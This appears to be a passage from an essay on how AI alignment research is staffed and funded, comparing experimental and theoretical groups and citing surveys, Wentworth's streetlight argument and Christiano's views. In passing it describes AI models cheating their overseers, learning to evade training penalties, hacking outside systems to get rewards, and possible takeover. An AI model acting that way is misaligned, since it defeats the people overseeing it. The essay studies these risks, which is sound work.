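This is a reasonable argument for the program, but it relies on the number of people alone. One exceptional engineer could matter more than the other nine, and some safety methods also improve products and speed up sales. A more exact comparison would have to estimate how much each person advances or delays dangerous systems, which nobody can measure well.

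Theorists face this temptation too, but to a lesser degree. Gillen worried that by joining Resolution his team might contribute to research that makes AI more capable. His best guess was that Resolution would use only existing capabilities, and he said that joining didn't mean endorsing everything else it does.

### Mathematicians whose prospects have worsened

AI's recent progress in mathematics could make alignment theory easier to staff. If it convinces young mathematicians that they can no longer expect a good academic career, they will have less to lose by leaving academia.

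Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, report a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85% were graduate students, and the majority worked in pure mathematics. Of the 266 who answered a question about their chance of continuing in academic mathematics, 69.9% said it had fallen over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, adds that only 9% thought their chance had risen, 76% expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get, and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

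The three MIT researchers warn against treating the survey as rigorous. It spread through colleagues they had asked to circulate it and by word of mouth, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. It closed on October 8, 2026, and almost everyone had answered before October 6, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems. A survey a week later might have given different results. The researchers also asked only about people's expectations, not their past actions.

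The question about staying in mathematics also didn't ask why mathematicians' chance of staying had changed. AI is a more likely explanation than funding for most of the change, because they were describing a couple of months in 2026 when AI was making rapid progress in their subject. But funding may have hurt their prospects too. *Before the Exodus?*, a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists after US funding policy changed in early 2025, found that the share likely to stay in academia had fallen by 22 percentage points, to barely half.

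Other mathematicians were more hopeful. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter who spoke to over 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia in the summer of 2026 was surprised to find many optimistic about AI's impact. They included prominent professors as well as students. Brandenberger and colleagues had started their survey partly because famous mathematicians can speculate about AI from secure jobs.

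To see how worse prospects might affect entry, suppose a mathematician's present career is worth *a*. They have a 40% chance of an alignment post worth 100 and can otherwise return to mathematics. The expected gain from trying is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6a − a = 0.4(100 − a).

The gain is 4 when *a* is 90, and rises to 20 if AI reduces *a* to 50. But if this leads twice as many mathematicians to apply for the same number of posts, each applicant's chance of getting one halves to 20%, and the gain falls to 10. So without money for more posts, much of the larger pool will go unhired.

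AI also reduces the value of the skills these mathematicians would bring. A theory group that can get proofs from an AI needs fewer people to prove lemmas and more people to choose what to prove. Some respondents might not want such a job. One said they enjoyed "maximum AI" mathematics less than what they were used to, and might prefer to leave.

The published responses contain little sign so far of people moving into alignment. One person wrote that their main alternative was AI safety, if they became worried enough about existential risk and thought they could help. Another wondered whether to study something more applied. Brandenberger and colleagues printed only about half of the free responses, chosen at random, so the unprinted half may include a few more like the first one.

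If just four of the roughly 186 respondents whose chance of staying had fallen went into alignment theory full-time, they would add a third to the 12 full-time equivalents in McAleese's 2025 count. They could probably start soonest on well-posed questions in complexity theory or learning theory. People hiring for agent foundations would have more applicants, but would still have to find the ones who are good at choosing definitions.

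### Junior engineers

Experimental groups have had an advantage in recruiting because engineers have a well-paid job to fall back on. AI may be weakening that advantage for junior engineers, since it can now do much of the programming they used to do. If a junior engineer's fallback pay drops from 120 to 70, expected pay from trying alignment research falls to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 = 82. The specialist in agent foundations still expects 76, so the engineer's lead shrinks from 36 to 6.

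Judging by what employers told MATS, alignment groups are also likely to have fewer places for junior engineers. If the chance of a lasting post halves to 20%, the engineer expects 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76, the same as the specialist. These figures are again illustrative, and the fallback may not fall as low as 70.

A junior engineer who does get an alignment post would then have a strong financial reason to keep it, because leaving would mean earning 70 instead of 100. Senior engineers, who get more out of AI tools, are probably becoming more valuable to AI companies. Experimental groups could therefore spend less to keep juniors and even more on the people who supervise them.

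## How much staffing explains, and whether it selected the right research

Experimental groups have been easier to staff, supervise and fund, and until recently they could offer engineers a much safer career. But researchers might have turned to experiments even if theory groups had been just as easy to run, because capable language models gave them real systems to study.

### The scientific case for experiments

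Before such models existed, someone who worried that an AI would cheat its overseers could only reason about a hypothetical one. Today a researcher can catch a real model cheating, change its training and see whether it stops. Paul Christiano describes a related problem in *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post announcing that he again leads the theory group he founded. Developers can penalize bad behavior in training, but the model may only learn to try harder to avoid the penalty. Theorists could describe this failure without a real model to test, but Christiano says the evidence of the last few years has made it look more likely.

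Much early theory also concerned systems unlike the ones companies later built. One LessWrong commenter, who gave up on agent foundations later than he should have, complained that the field sometimes assumed an AI with infinite computing power, or a strict boundary between the AI's decision-making and the outside world. Real networks have limited computing power, and researchers can inspect and alter their internals. A reader of *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* thought earlier theorists mostly wanted to invent new algorithms that people could align, and weren't trying to align deep learning. When companies built powerful AI with deep learning anyway, the theory lost its intended use, although nobody had refuted its theorems. Open Philanthropy's advisors had feared something like this in 2016.

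In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, said she expected experiments to make up the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, measured by either hours or credit for the result. Among researchers who shared her view of the problem, she was usually more excited about those running experiments. The main exception was ARC's theoretical work, and she warned that she had a large conflict of interest there because ARC's founder is her husband.

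Her comparison is useful because theorists and experimenters often disagree about what makes alignment hard, and she was comparing people who agreed. But she thought a lot of empirical work was less exciting than it could be, partly because the people doing it concentrated on difficulties she considered less central.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Cotra about the present. He thought the previous five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable and done almost nothing for alignment, apart from work on making models transparent. He also found it strange to be unexcited by theory, since theory had established that there was a problem. Cotra answered that describing a problem is different from solving it. She valued the argument that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, but saw much less value in attempted solutions such as *Logical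 Induction*. She compared the early theorists to founders who own about 10% of their company once it has grown large.

Habryka's verdict on experiments was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, have since found training methods that reduce several kinds of misbehavior, even on tests the researchers had never seen. But in 2026 a reader of *Returning to ARC* made a similar complaint, that as far as they could tell, models from different companies had broken into outside computer systems at roughly similar rates, although the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. If that's right, people have so far learned more from experiments about how models fail than about how to prevent those failures.

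### Whether lessons from today's models will last

The same disagreement appeared in the replies to *PSA*, Nguyen and Barnett's post about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The two later called their original title unnecessarily provocative. They said that they were neutral about whether the shortage was bad and that neither works on alignment.

Christiano was the commenter who put the number at a few hundred. He thought machine-learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists predictably underrate foundational work, but that it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. He also gave a reason unrelated to staffing why a field might drift toward experiments. As AI improves, problems in existing systems get closer to the ones researchers worry about in the long run, so incremental work looks more and more exciting.

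Another commenter asked why the post counted ARC's speculative attempt to explain neural networks but left out people who make existing models more honest or study how they generalize, as if any contact with a leading model disqualified the work. Someone replied that we may learn little about superintelligent systems from methods for current ones, and that people trying to align current systems will gravitate toward methods that work only because the model is weak.

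Several participants argued from history. One claimed that trial and error guided by a narrow understanding had built every new science since the eighteenth century. Others objected that general relativity and stealth aircraft depended on theory. Another pointed out that canning came about 50 years before germ theory explained it, and steam engines about 100 years before thermodynamics. These examples show that people can often make something work before they understand it, but not that they can do so when one failure could be final. The failures in earlier fields could be much smaller, and one commenter noted that an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory had killed only five people.

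A lot therefore depends on how many attempts people will get. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that fewer researchers now think they must get alignment right on the first try. It quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks people can fail many times and still recover. He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress has so far been smooth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, however, still fears that there won't be enough time to iterate.

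If Garriga-Alonso is right, experiments on each generation of models help prepare for the next, but Yudkowsky's view implies that nobody can safely run the most important experiment. A commenter on *PSA* accepted that theory without tests has a poor record, but preferred a method that probably won't work to building the system that kills everyone.

Christiano's position is between these two. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He doesn't expect the breakdown to show researchers what to do next. A model that hacks into a website to get a reward and one that tries to take over a government could be doing much the same thing with different levels of ability. But he also says his 2016 writing underrated scientific understanding of AI, which he now thinks should be the large majority of alignment work.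 Much of that understanding comes from experiments, so Christiano, who heads the best-known theory group, doesn't think most of the field should do what his group does.

### What each explanation predicts

The scientific and labor-side explanations make different predictions about when experimental work grew, which kinds of theory grew, and why people changed direction.

| | If capable models caused the shift | If staffing caused it |
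|---|---|---|
| Timing | Experiments grow once models are worth studying | Experiments grow once money and training places appear |
| Precise theory problems | Theory stays small even when it is easy to staff | Theory grows where someone has made its problems precise |
| Reasons people give | They learn more from experiments | They find jobs, mentors and quicker feedback |

The evidence on timing favors models as the trigger. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples, in 2020. Most of the full-time equivalents in McAleese's count are at organizations that started in 2021 or later. Some prominent researchers, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike, Christiano and Rohin Shah, were already doing empirical alignment work a few years before Redwood Research existed, and so before most of the training programs and specialist groups.

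MIRI's kind of theory didn't decline for lack of money. Open Philanthropy's later grants to MIRI were larger than its 2016 grant, and MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024 because its leaders had lost confidence in the research.

Money may still explain how quickly experimental work grew. Open Philanthropy made its grants for alignment projects using deep learning in 2022, when many of the new groups were starting. McAleese's figures for past years are too rough to show whether hiring rose after a new model or after a new grant.

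More people have come forward where theorists have made their problems precise, as the staffing explanation predicts. ARC's contest and the Alignment Project both attracted many newcomers. ARC now has a clear standard to beat, and Christiano expects it to grow rapidly over the next few months, while agent foundations has stayed very small. But the contest and the Alignment Project also offered money, and ARC's expected growth coincides with its founder's return. Precise problems are often better science, too. A funder could separate these causes by offering equal grants for vague and precise theory questions and comparing the applicants, but nobody seems to have tried this.

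People who changed direction mostly give scientific reasons. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents his team's move to testable proxy tasks as a way to have more impact. The commenter who gave up on agent foundations said theory had held him back because speculating about it was fun, while experiments involved more drudgery, so at least one feature of the work itself favored theory.

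These statements are weak evidence against a labor-side explanation. People are more likely to defend a public change of direction with an argument about research than with one about salaries or mentors. Testability is also both a scientific and a managerial reason, because the result a researcher uses to judge whether an idea is wrong is the same one a manager uses to decide whether to continue. And people who wanted to do theory but found no mentor probably never wrote a post about it.

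### Why nobody can divide the credit

Even with perfect records, it might not be possible to attribute, say, 60% of the shift to models and 40% to staffing. Suppose a field starts with 20 experimenters. Capable models alone would multiply that number by six, because there would be more useful experiments to run. Better staffing alone would multiply it by five, because more people could start and get paid.

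| | Old staffing | Better staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models | 20 | 100 |
| Capable models | 120 | 600 |

With both capable models and better staffing, the field gains 580 people and reaches 600. Without capable models it would have 500 fewer people, and without better staffing it would have 480 fewer. Those losses add up to 980, far more than the total gain, because most of the growth needed both causes.

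The two causes probably work together as follows. Once a model is capable enough to study, a mentor can give a newcomer a ten-week project on it. The newcomer publishes a result, which helps a funder or company decide to hire them, and a few years later they can supervise others. Their code and tests also make the next project easier to start. Funders get better at judging the kind of work they see most often, and may then ask for more of it.

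You also can't tell from a headcount whether theory has too few people, because some kinds of work take more hours than others. If alignment needed 50 hours of experiments for every hour of theory, the right share of theorists would be 1/51, or about 2%, which matches their share in McAleese's table. If it needed only five hours of experiments, the right share would be 1/6, or about 17%. Cotra's claim about hours, if correct, would justify a large experimental majority, but she didn't estimate a ratio.

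### Alice stops and Bob continues

John Wentworth, a theorist who studies natural abstractions, thinks the field has ended up with the wrong work. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post, he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth takes this as given, linking to other posts for the evidence, and focuses on why it happens.

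Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates who enter the field through a training program or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem in ARC's prize contest. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems. He produces some small but tangible outputs, so he feels he is making progress and funders continue to support him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether humanity survives, but such progress is very hard to measure compared with Bob's visible outputs.

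A field can end up working mostly on easy problems even if nobody in it prefers them. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 70% of those on hard problems give up or lose their funding, compared with 20% of those on easy ones. After three years, about 1.4 people are left on hard problems (50 × 0.3³) and 25.6 on easy ones (50 × 0.8³), so 95% of those remaining work on easy problems. A survey of why the remaining researchers chose their problems would miss nearly everyone who had started on hard ones.

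The field would have the same composition if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, as Wentworth acknowledges. His selection argument can therefore explain the composition, but can't by itself show that it is bad.

Wentworth's argument applies to any work that is easy to show, not only to experiments, although experiments usually produce something to show sooner. Alice's problem and Bob's both involve a good deal of theory, and complexity theorists are now proving theorems about debate. Wentworth also says that theorists aren't the only people who can make progress on hard problems.

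### Carol turns away

Selection doesn't explain why people who stay in the field change problems, so Wentworth adds a third newcomer, Carol, who is also studying how to get an AI to report what it knows. She realizes that if an AI tampered with the sensors people rely on, researchers would have no reliable signal to train on or learn from. She briefly wonders whether the problem can be solved without accurate sensor feedback. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has considered the real problem. She sees nowhere to start and, almost by reflex, goes back to something easier.

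She finds a justification only afterwards. She may say that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that solving an easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI will help with the rest. According to Wentworth, most people in her position don't think about justifying the work, because everyone around them treats it as useful.

Wentworth may be right about some people, but it's hard to know which. Each of Carol's justifications can also be a sensible research strategy, and Wentworth says that someone who turns away from the hard problem will always find another justification. A researcher who has thought carefully about the hard problem and chosen an easier one would therefore look the same to him as Carol. It would help to ask researchers in advance how they expect to get from the easier version to the full problem, and to check later whether they tried.

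Employers can also influence which research gets selected. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company consulting two safety experts. One thinks alignment is so hard that nobody should race to build more capable AI, while the other's views can, with some effort, be read as allowing it. The company adopts the second expert's views, in an even more convenient form. The post *What just happened?* argues that motivated reasoning was extreme inside AI companies and helped people hide their real motives from themselves and others. Neither post measures how often this happens, but it's a plausible risk when the same company pays for safety research and for the products that research might delay.

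A comment on *A rocket interpretability analogy* suggests that newcomers also copy whoever seems to be doing well. People who study models' internal workings have more money, more confidence and more new colleagues than those who say alignment is hard and requires a lot of careful philosophy and mathematics. This would draw newcomers toward experiments before they had tried either kind of work.

### Physicists as recruits

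Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can make progress on the hard problems, since they would have results to show and less reason to turn away. He estimates that this takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not the degree, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. After trying to train people without this background, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

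He mainly blames the field's recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which he says attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He would also like the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they get recognition for progress on hard problems. He points to ILIAD as an early sign of this, an alignment theory conference where he thought many participants saw ways forward.

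People who see a way forward may still not make progress, though, and Wentworth's evidence is his impression of the people he has met. His proposal is probably easier to carry out now than when he made it, because mathematicians' academic prospects have worsened and Iliad's course already recruits physicists, among others. Someone would still have to supply well-posed problems and mentors, or the physicists might stop for the same reason as Alice.

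### Replies to Wentworth

In LessWrong's review of its 2024 posts, one reviewer gave Wentworth's post −4 points and another gave it +4. The negative reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is choosing problems people can make progress on, as researchers should.

The expected value of a year's work is the value of a solution multiplied by the chance of finding one. Suppose solving Alice's problem is worth 100 and she has a 0.5% chance of solving it in a year, while solving Bob's is worth 5 and he has a 20% chance. Alice's year is then worth 0.5 and Bob's is worth 1, so Bob has chosen well. But if 500 people already work on problems like Bob's, the next person may add only a tenth as much, or 0.1, and would do more good by joining Alice. One participant in the debate over Wentworth's post made this argument for theory. They agreed that experimental safety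 research is valuable, but thought an additional researcher would now do more good on foundations because far fewer people work on them.

The reply about tractability also assumes that people can estimate both Bob's chance of producing something and the value of what he produces. The chance becomes clear within months, but the value may stay uncertain for years. Funders can therefore overestimate the value of work like his even when they judge its tractability correctly.

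The negative reviewer also said Wentworth had his facts wrong, particularly about the technical background of people at MATS. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for 60 participants. At least 88% had a bachelor's degree, 10% were studying for a doctorate and 13% already had one. So most weren't undergraduates when they reached the program, though some may have first heard about alignment in a student club. But only about eight of the 60 had a doctorate in any subject, so Wentworth could still be right that most recruits have less technical knowledge than a physics postdoc. The figures can't show whether the hard problems require that knowledge.

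The reviewer credits Leo Gao with a different objection, that most work in many fields is bad, often predictably, but a few people do good work anyway. A field with many weak papers could therefore still be healthy. The comparison with other fields doesn't help much if weak work takes mentors and money away from the few good projects, and supervisors were already scarce in 2025. But Wentworth still needs to show both that most work is easy and that good work on hard problems is disappearing.

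Some critics thought theory had the worse problem. The commenter who had given up on agent foundations called it "a castle in the clouds" and thought the field had waited too long to start experimenting. Adam Shai, who disagrees with many aspects of mainstream alignment research, warned that people easily trick themselves with philosophically beautiful ideas. "The test is what you can do with the ideas," he wrote. One of ILIAD's organizers appreciated Wentworth's praise but was uncomfortable with the conference's place in what he called a culture war. He expected that if theory succeeds, it will be by engaging with ordinary experimental work.

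A good reason to doubt Wentworth's proposal for a separate community is that physicists who judge only one another's work could come to reward elegance, just as funders can reward output. This would be less likely if they had to predict something about a real network or prove a theorem that others had already posed.

The positive reviewer found the accounts of recruitment and of turning away insightful, but disliked treating alignment as one big problem to solve. The reviewer thought that people with good curiosity and research taste could do great work by trying to understand AI more deeply. Carol's return to an easier question is a retreat if the aim is to solve one known problem, but she may have found a better question if the aim is to understand how these systems work.

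### Disputes about labor and about alignment

Some of these disagreements concern how people and money move through the field, and a funder could investigate them without knowing how to align an AI. Others depend on facts about future AI systems.

| Disagreement | Mainly about | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Do funders favor visible output over valuable work? | Labor | Experts' later ratings of projects that funders renewed or dropped |
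| Would physicists do better than current recruits? | Labor | Several groups working on the same hard problem |
| Will today's methods work on much stronger AI? | Alignment | Old methods, unchanged, on each new generation of models |
| Can people recover from a serious failure? | Alignment | Smaller failures, though a takeover might differ |
| Where would one more researcher help most? | Both | Estimates of each problem's value and how many people it can use |

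People who agree about alignment can still disagree about how to staff the field. Christiano thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods won't break down before AI is broadly superhuman, but he also thinks people undervalue work like ARC's. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including some smaller benefits, he expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. Someone who accepted these figures could still prefer to hire experimenters if they thought an empirical project would reduce the risk more.

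ARC's work may also test the staffing explanation. Its plan assumes that everything a neural network does has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation by automated search is not much harder than training the network to produce the behavior, which he thinks is less likely than not. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. A failure with enough staff, good AI tools and a clear standard to beat would suggest that the obstacle was scientific. If ARC succeeds, the field will have been slow to staff an important project.
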